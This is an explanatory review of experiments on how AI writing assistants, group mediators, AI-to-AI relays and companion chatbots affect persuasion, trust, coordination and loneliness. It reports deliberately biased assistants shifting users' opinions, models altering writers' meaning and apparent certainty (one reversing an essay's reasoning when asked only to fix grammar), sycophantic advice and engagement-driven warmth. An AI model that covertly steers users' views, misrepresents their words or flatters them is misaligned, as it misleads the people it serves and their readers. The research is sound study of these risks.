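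Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because both teams measured it only in the short term. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The suggested arguments may also still be fresh in their minds when they take the survey, in which case the shift would probably fade soon. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For that to happen, a biased assistant would have to reach people as they write about the election, and the effect would have to last until they vote.

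The researchers also biased all these assistants on purpose. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models available in November 2024 wrote when the request didn't ask for a slant. It combined thousands of real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. On at least 70% of the issues, each model expressed the same stance in half or more of its answers. That stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini had a usual stance on 180 issues, neutral on 69 and favourable or critical on 111. Few people would object to some of these stances, such as its criticism of domestic violence. Ordinary assistants therefore lean too, but less consistently than the deliberately biased ones.

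### From proposing ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions affect the act of writing. They gave 19 people the social media task and interviewed them immediately afterwards, replaying each session and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking when a suggestion appeared.

Writers normally search their memory for an idea, put it into words and then judge the result. The AI's suggestions disrupted this process because they appeared after a pause of about two seconds, when people are working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Instead of working out what they thought, writers decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort.

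Many participants kept a suggestion simply because it did not contradict their views or because they admired the prose. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Two others began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

Participants then edited the suggested text and added to it. One deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media is good overall, and supported other accepted sentences with personal experiences. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some people wrote a rebuttal to it. Participants felt in control throughout because they could change or delete anything, but they could judge only the ideas that the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how newspapers influence which issues people think about, even when they don't change people's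 opinions.

The team also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who wrote with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the saved time reading and judging its suggestions. When the assistant suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the text people typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

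These figures partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, because a person who mentions loneliness will get more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. These are the same sessions that Jakesch and colleagues analysed, so they help explain the original result but do not independently confirm it.

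Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers show suggestions at the cursor only when the direction of the sentence is already clear, and put new ideas in a sidebar. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. Writing them down first protects the writer's ideas, but AI may still change how the writer comes across to others.

### How readers see the writer

In the largest study of readers, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 British adults wrote about politics, each starting with their own version, and 11,091 others rated the results. In the main study, in June and July 2025, 1,501 writers each received three political propositions, such as that Britain should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of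 at least 100 words.

Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the finished text. The writers had to make any edits needed for this version to reflect their opinion, and then choose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They edited the AI text in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. About half of those who preferred the AI version said that it reflected their opinion better.

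Other people then rated both versions on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers probably wouldn't send the AI version. The table shows some of the differences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
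| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed better educated with AI. The odds that a reader would place them above a given level of education were 5.3 times as high, so if half of readers would do so without AI, about 84% would with it. Writers seemed richer, too, and more likely to be native English speakers.

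The three models had similar effects. The average change across the scales was about 10 points when the AI worked from a rating or a list of reasons, and 5 or 6 when it reworked a finished paragraph. Writing a full paragraph first and giving it to the AI therefore reduced the distortion by about half.

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions. For example, the standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Some of that difference would appear without AI, because writers who get unusually low ratings for one paragraph tend to get higher ones for the next. That tendency does not explain the fall in the standard deviation.

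Readers can't correct for this, because hesitant and confident people end up sounding much the same, as with the invented editor that turned "I think" into "clearly". Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. This is the most important result for coordination, because readers knew less about the writers even though the text was clearer.

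Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report what looks like the opposite effect on extremity. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without AI. But the heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions in the first place. A model may also hedge if it receives only a question, whereas the models in the British study always received the writer's position.

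Both studies found that AI can change a writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the essay sound more certain, and reversed its reasoning by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

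### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers in their study which changes they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, the writers rated seeming clearer at 81 and seeming more extreme at 35. Yet they approved text that made them seem more extreme.

Perhaps the writers did not know about the effects of AI. In a second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most of them saw pop-up messages about these effects, such as that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". They had to acknowledge the message before editing the AI text and again before choosing a version. The messages had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it, so not knowing about the general risk does not seem to be the main reason. But the messages only described what AI tends to do. Showing writers how readers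 would see the paragraph in front of them might work better.

The third study, with 769 writers, tested changes to the AI. Without any change, AI text made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers first added a 113-word instruction that described this problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's position. The distortion fell to 6.2 points, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

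The more successful method, reranking, selected among several drafts, much as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did to make chatbots more persuasive. It worked in four steps:

1. The assistant wrote ten versions from the writer's list of reasons.
2. A model trained on readers' ratings predicted how extreme each version would seem.
3. A second model predicted from the list how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed.
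4. The program chose the version that came closest to that prediction, with a larger penalty for seeming too extreme than for seeming too moderate.

Choosing less extreme versions reduced the distortion to 3.4 points, less than half of what it had been, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so the remedy also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. A company that trains its assistant on which text users keep would have little reason to adopt this remedy, and further training might undo it. Training for users' approval could have a similar result to training for time spent, because the company's measure of success does not include the reader.

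### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They selected 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair had a human version and an AI-assisted version by the same writer. Readers had formed very different impressions of the two versions in half of the pairs and similar impressions in the other half.

A group of 802 new readers played a trust game with real money. For each paragraph, they had 20p and could give any part of it to the author. They understood that the author would receive three times what they gave and decide how much to return. Readers gave authors 1.56p more on average when the text was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p in the high-distortion pairs and 0.58p in the low-distortion ones.

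Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs and undetectable in the low-distortion pairs.

In the two studies, readers trusted the AI-assisted text more overall, and the advantage was greatest where AI had changed their impressions most. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the researchers selected the pairs of paragraphs by their ratings instead of randomly varying the amount of distortion. AI changed weak writing the most, so the high-distortion pairs may contain many poor human paragraphs that almost any competent rewrite would have beaten. The measure of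 distortion also counts gains in clarity and information, not just false impressions of the writer, and readers may have good reason to find a more informative paragraph more persuasive.

### What readers lose

The writers in these studies approved the AI text and often preferred it. With AI's help, a person who struggles to put an argument on paper comes across as clear and well informed. Prejudiced readers also lose some information that they might have used against the writer, such as signs that the writer is an immigrant or has little schooling.

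Strength of feeling is different, because people need to know how strongly others feel in order to compromise. Suppose the residents of a street write to each other about whether to have parking spaces or a cycle lane. If those who slightly prefer the parking sound as certain as those who can't manage without it, their neighbours can't tell who needs it more. Each resident may be happy with their own letter but still be worse off because of the letters they received.

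Readers don't seem to give less weight to polished messages by default, though doing so could protect them. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. People who heard nothing about AI liked Alex as much as people who were told that Alex had written every word. Those who were told that AI had written the whole message rated Alex more than a standard deviation lower. Those who were told only that AI might have written it gave ratings consistent with assuming about a 19% chance that it had. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

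The emails were imaginary, and the experiment took place in November 2024, so readers may have become more suspicious since. But it suggests that voluntary labels might not solve the problem, because writers who admit to using AI face a large penalty that they could avoid by keeping quiet.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from strangers reading a single short text. A friend who receives an unusually cheerful message can compare it with years of earlier ones, or call to ask what is wrong. Writers may also edit more carefully when a job or a friendship depends on the result. The main study covered only British political opinions and models from 2025. Single-sitting experiments also can't show whether edits add up across a network, as the formal models suggest they might, or whether people pick up an assistant's vocabulary.

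Readers and writers also did not have to make any decisions together. The trust game came closest, but the researchers had fixed the returns in advance, and every reader got back one and a half times what they gave. The game therefore measured how much readers trusted the writers, but not whether the writers were trustworthy.

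## Experiments on groups that talk through or alongside AI

In a smaller number of experiments, people talked in groups, chose whom to stay with or made decisions together while AI was present. Some of these provide the best evidence that AI can help people work together, though the results depend heavily on the goal the AI was given.

### Words that outlast the chatbot

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) tested whether an AI's words carry over into later conversations between people. In the first experiment, 97 people at an American university used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. System instructions made the drafts warm for some people and formal for others. "Sorry" appeared in the sessions of 35 people who had the warm version and three who had the formal one. Each person then explained their approach face to face for about five minutes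 to an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

People naturally reuse the vocabulary of a task they have just done, so the researchers compared the words in each person's speech with those in their own chatbot session and in the session of someone who had used the other version. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own session and 2.79 from the other person's, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The effect was small, but it carried over from a screen to speech after the chatbot session ended. The experiment does not show how long it lasts or whether a colleague would have picked up the words in turn.

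In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the rules behind some cursed treasure chests. A voice presented as an AI called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed times with recorded hints. Half the teams got useful hints and the rest got misleading or obvious ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. After useful hints in a human voice, teams used the AI's term for a key object an estimated 15 percentage points more often. The increase was about 11 points after poor hints in a human voice, and it disappeared after poor hints in a robotic voice.

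Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. Afterwards, members answered questions about how far they agreed on strategy, which measured their shared mental model, or common understanding of what is happening and what to do next. Teams given poor hints in a human voice reported less agreement and rarely said "we", while those given poor hints in a robotic voice reported more agreement and said "we" more often. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people found the robotic voice easier to treat as an outsider and united against it.

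Each combination of voice and hints had only five teams, and pronouns are a rough guide to cohesion. Every team heard the voice, so the experiment can't show whether teams would have been closer without it. Riedl and colleagues think a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, although a sheet is easier to check than a chatbot that writes something new for each user. A shared source of words may help a team, as long as it doesn't direct everyone's attention to the wrong thing.

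### Suggestions that keep a mixed group together

An assistant's tone may also affect whom people are willing to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had Americans discuss divisive topics in chat rooms that started with three or four people. After each of four three-minute rounds, people could move to another room or open a new one. The researchers measured how much people ended up grouped with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

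The researchers randomly assigned 60 sessions to three conditions. People in the first had no AI. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's view, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the third, which the researchers call relational assistance, the model also received the views of the others in the room and instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. Sorting by opinion fell by 0.135 with relational assistance and changed little in the other two conditions. But with the one-sided suggestions, opinions in different rooms moved further apart than they did without AI.

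Only about 6% of people changed their stated position at any point, so the AI affected who people talked with rather than their views. It did not make people more likely to switch rooms, but it affected which rooms they ended up in. Friendlier conversation is a plausible reason, since rooms with many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. However, the researchers did not vary friendliness directly and used software to score it. A quarter of the people with relational assistance never used a suggestion. Those who relied on the suggestions most also sent the most messages, so a few people could set the tone of a room.

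In 20 further sessions, participants received only an on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative, and sorting did not change. This comparison is weaker because those sessions took place in May 2026, at least eight months after the others.

The participants were anonymous, spent half an hour together and had nothing to decide. Huq and colleagues add that less sorting is not always better, for instance if staying in a mixed group exposes someone to harassment. People also sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. Someone who stays because the others seem open to their view may therefore be responding to the program's wording rather than the others' attitudes, a problem familiar from the writing experiments.

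### The Habermas Machine

An earlier system from Google DeepMind writes the group's common position itself. Its makers called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through communication. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It ran on Chinchilla, a model older than ChatGPT, and worked as follows:

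1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group votes on the leading drafts.
5. Members criticise the winner, and the system uses their comments to write and rank new versions.

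*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simulated election. When the original team removed parts of the system, they found that the election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

The voting rule can therefore decide what a group appears to agree on. Suppose three of five members prefer draft A to B and B to C, while the other two have the opposite order. The system used the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, so A would beat each of the others by three votes to two and win. A rule that protected the least satisfied member would choose B, which is nobody's last choice. Rankings also make it harder to gain influence by exaggerating, but they discard real differences in how strongly people feel.

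*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest preference given that 50% would mean none. But the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes, and groups were less divided afterwards. Huq and colleagues point out that people who only read one another's opinions did not converge in the same way. The AI's first statements gave minority views roughly proportional weight and its revised statements gave them more, so it did not simply side with the majority.

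*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes the system's goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never treated consensus as the target of deliberation. A more practical problem is that some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, discusses a later study of how information about AI affects participation, and concludes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those people stay away, even a fair voting rule will not represent them.

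### Agreeing on the wrong plan

Approval is also a risky goal when people know different things. Suppose Dina, Ed and Fay are choosing between a field and a car park for a street fair. They all know that the field is larger and free. Only Dina knows that the car park has electricity, only Ed knows that it has toilets, and only Fay knows that it drains well after rain. If every advantage counts equally, each of them prefers the field, because each knows two reasons for it and one for the car park, even though together they know three reasons for the car park.

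If all three write only that they prefer the field, a mediator that seeks approval will propose the field, and everyone will endorse it. They will all turn up at the same place at the same time, but they will have coordinated on the worse plan.

People can also agree and still fail to coordinate. Everyone might approve a statement that the fair should be "somewhere convenient", and then Dina drives to the field while Ed waits in the car park. The experiments with the Habermas Machine measured approval and changes of view, so they could not detect either failure.

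Psychologists call a problem like the fair a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that a group can't solve one by majority vote alone, because members have to exchange and combine what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a hidden profile to test a different kind of AI mediator. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each candidate had ten attributes, and each member saw six of them: four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. Each member's information favored a different candidate.

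GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In a third of the groups it wrote to everyone, in another third each member had a private assistant, and the rest had no AI.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 26 of 46 (57%) with each kind of assistant. Groups with private assistants did as well as those with a shared one, perhaps because members still had a group chat that everyone could read. This fits the earlier argument that private messages do most harm when they replace public ones. Groups with the shared assistant mentioned more of the private facts about the best candidate, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which is too close to 1.7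 to rule out chance.

Part of the improvement may be in agreement rather than accuracy. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and AI made unanimous votes much more common. An assistant could therefore raise the score by helping to persuade one member when the other two had already chosen correctly. Still, the groups agreed more often even though the AI had instructions to interrupt hasty agreement, which is encouraging for anyone designing a mediator, at least where members want the same thing. Here they did, because they earned a bonus only if everyone voted for the best candidate. On a real hiring committee, a member with a favourite may keep quiet about that candidate's faults.

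### When AI passes messages to AI

All these systems need people to read, write and come back, which limits how many will take part. To avoid this limit, *Habermolt* (2026) describes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Messages would then pass between programs before any person saw them.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied how a message changes as AI agents pass it along. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result and the same instruction, and so on for 100 passes. At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

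One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, about nine of its 26 details survived, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20 passes. The city's name always survived, but quotations and hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", usually disappeared within a few passes. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for people who read the original. Only 1% of those who read the final version could identify the councillor who had voted against the plan. They supported the project about as much as readers of the original did, but would have been less prepared for a dispute over its cost.

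The model made tentative claims firmer and overconfident ones more cautious. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. In the relayed versions, the range of certainty shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. Readers found the relayed versions more credible, whether the original had been tentative or certain. As with the invented editor that turned "I think" into "clearly", readers could no longer tell a guess from a well-supported claim.

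Negative emotions changed most at the end of the chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along posts about leaving a job, each written to express one emotion. After 100 passes, another LLM still recognised anger in 94% of the angry posts and anxiety in 96% of the anxious ones, but disgust in only 4% of the disgusted ones. Rewriting the posts for a human reader then cut anger to 59% and anxiety to 27%, and most of the posts that lost their original emotion at this step now expressed hope. Ordinary assistants write for people all the time, so a team could miss a colleague's worry about a deadline because a summary made it sound like optimism. However, the study tested rewriting for a human reader only on posts that had already been through the chain.

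They also used only one model and told it to share the important parts, which encourages it to drop the rest. Few real messages will go through 100 programs, although the losses early in the chain suggest that short chains matter too. People also lose details and hedges when they retell a story, and the experiment had no human chain for comparison. Sending the original along with the summary would solve much of the problem for anyone willing to read the original.

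### One person with AI, two people without

AI can also take a colleague's place. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. For a day, 791 employees developed proposals for real problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs, chosen at random, had a tool based on GPT-4. Expert judges then rated the proposals without knowing whether people had worked alone or in pairs, or with or without AI.

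| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 SD |
| One person with AI | +0.37 SD |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 SD |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. People who worked alone with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than those who worked alone without it.

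Having a second person still helped somewhat. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for individuals without AI. Pairs without AI were the best at judging their own work, picking the strongest of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The AI-assisted proposals were also more similar to one another, which could matter to a company that wants varied proposals to choose from.

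One employee with AI may be able to replace two without it when the task is a first draft, but the experiment ended with a written proposal that nobody had to carry out. When a chemist and a marketer write a plan together, each learns what the other intends to do and can object. A chemist who gets the marketing view from a chatbot still has to persuade the marketing department. Most of the pairs were also strangers working remotely for a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams whose members already rely on each other.

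### Who sets the goal

These systems had different tasks, and the people involved could see different amounts of what the AI did.

| Study | The AI's task | What people saw | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and colleagues | Write in a set tone, or give scripted hints | The drafts or hints | Shared words, attention and cohesion |
| Huq and colleagues | Reinforce the user's view, or also seek common ground | Suggestions for their own messages | Sorting by opinion |
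| Habermas Machine | Win the group's approval | The leading drafts | Agreement |
| Córdova and colleagues | Improve the discussion | Messages to them or to the group | Unanimous, correct choice |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Pass on the important parts | The final text | What survived and what readers understood |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Help with whatever users asked | Their own exchanges with the AI | Quality of a proposal |

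None of these comparisons tested whether people behave differently when they know the AI's goal. Knowing the goal might help them notice when an AI mediator glosses over a disagreement, but it might also discourage some of them from using the mediator.

In every study except the one at Procter & Gamble, researchers set the AI's goal, and they had no commercial reason to prefer busy groups to useful ones. A company that profits from attention might choose a different goal. In the chat rooms, relational assistance increased the number of messages by up to 20%, while the one-sided suggestions, which drove the rooms further apart, increased it by up to 38%. A company that judged the two assistants by activity alone would choose the one that made one-sided suggestions.

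## Trials of AI companions and flattering advice

Companion chatbots could weaken coordination by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. Several teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for weeks. They found that the conversations lifted people's mood for a while and that people became somewhat attached to a warm chatbot, but there was little lasting effect on loneliness in either direction. Flattering advice had a clearer effect on relationships, because people were less willing to mend a quarrel after a chatbot took their side.

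### A dial for warmth

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, simulated emotion, talked as if it had personal experiences, and showed a growing interest in the user.

Written instructions can make a chatbot warm, but a user can often undo them by asking for a different tone. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. An LLM turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own list at one of the layers:

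new list = original list + λ · v

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets how much of it is added. To find v, the researchers gathered thousands of pairs of replies, each pair containing a warm and a distant answer to the same message. An algorithm then adjusted v until adding it made the warm answers more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The researchers applied v to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves normally.

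Simulated users could barely override a strong dose of the vector. When they asked for a different style partway through a conversation, scores for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points when written instructions set the style instead. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated replies as warmer at each higher dose and almost equally coherent across doses.

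The vector also had the side effect of raising the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of agreeing with people.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a further survey about a month later. Most results below compare the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

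Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a smoker craves a cigarette they will hardly enjoy. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. The main measure of wanting was how strongly they agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

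In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about half because people tired of the warm versions and half because they grew to like the cold ones. They rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

Sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month for everyone, and faster for people with a warm chatbot. These people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, but ended it 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

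This fits the idea that wanting grew as liking faded. The 6-point gaps are clear, but the faster growth in sadness with warm versions only just reached statistical significance, and most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at an ending is also a rough measure of craving, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed taking part.

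The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them leave or stay to say goodbye, for no extra pay. 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice those for people who had had only one session, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random. The share who stayed did not differ on average between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. About 16% of those who did felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

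Averages can hide a minority who react badly. For 23% of participants, sadness rose over the month while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When they compared people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more for every 11. The classification depends only on the direction of each person's trends, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed. These results are better evidence that warmth raises the risk of dependency than that nearly a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

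### No lasting benefit from warmth

People felt slightly better straight after talking with a warm version than a cold one, but this advantage faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues also combined standard questionnaires into two scores: emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health, which covers loneliness and contact with friends and family. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04 SD, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10.

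With this many participants, the null result rules out all but very small effects of warmth at five to ten minutes a day. Using a chatbot at all could still have an effect, because people in both groups used one. The nearest comparison is with people who had a single session. Those who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 SD. Kirk and colleagues suggest that daily talks about feelings may take up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This comparison was not randomised either.

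Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a λ of 0.5) and were lower at a λ of 1, perhaps because people find a chatbot off-putting when it gushes or claims experiences it can't have had. Commercial chatbots may be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at a λ of 0.28. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact position on the scale, because GPT-4.1 was the only judge and the prompts were written to bring out this behaviour.

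A company that chose between these versions after one conversation would overestimate how much more people would enjoy the warm one a month later. But people still found the warm version more engaging on the last day, and it left them wanting more AI companionship. Longer testing alone might therefore not lead the company to choose a less warm chatbot.

### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones can't show whether a lonely person would do better with no chatbot. Other teams compared chatbots with other activities, and their results seem to conflict.

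The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which measured people's loneliness before and after a session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness fell about as much as it did for people who talked with another person, and more than it did for people who watched YouTube videos. Participants had expected less relief than they got. In a separate experiment, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. The researchers found that the relief came more from feeling heard than from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

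Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues reached a less favourable result in 2026 with 296 students in their first term at university. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were randomly assigned to spend two weeks texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day about their day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

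*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

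*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss a particular kind of subject. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could have caused either change.

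| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session, or a week | No activity, videos or a person | Less lonely soon after each use |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | A fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Small, mixed differences |
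| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | No detectable difference |

Much of the disagreement disappears once short-term relief and lasting loneliness are kept apart. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just before and after people used the chatbot. Li and colleagues gave students a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on the fifteenth day. Someone can feel better after every chat and still report at the end of two weeks that they often lack companionship. Li's students did in fact report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Li called the chatbot "a digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

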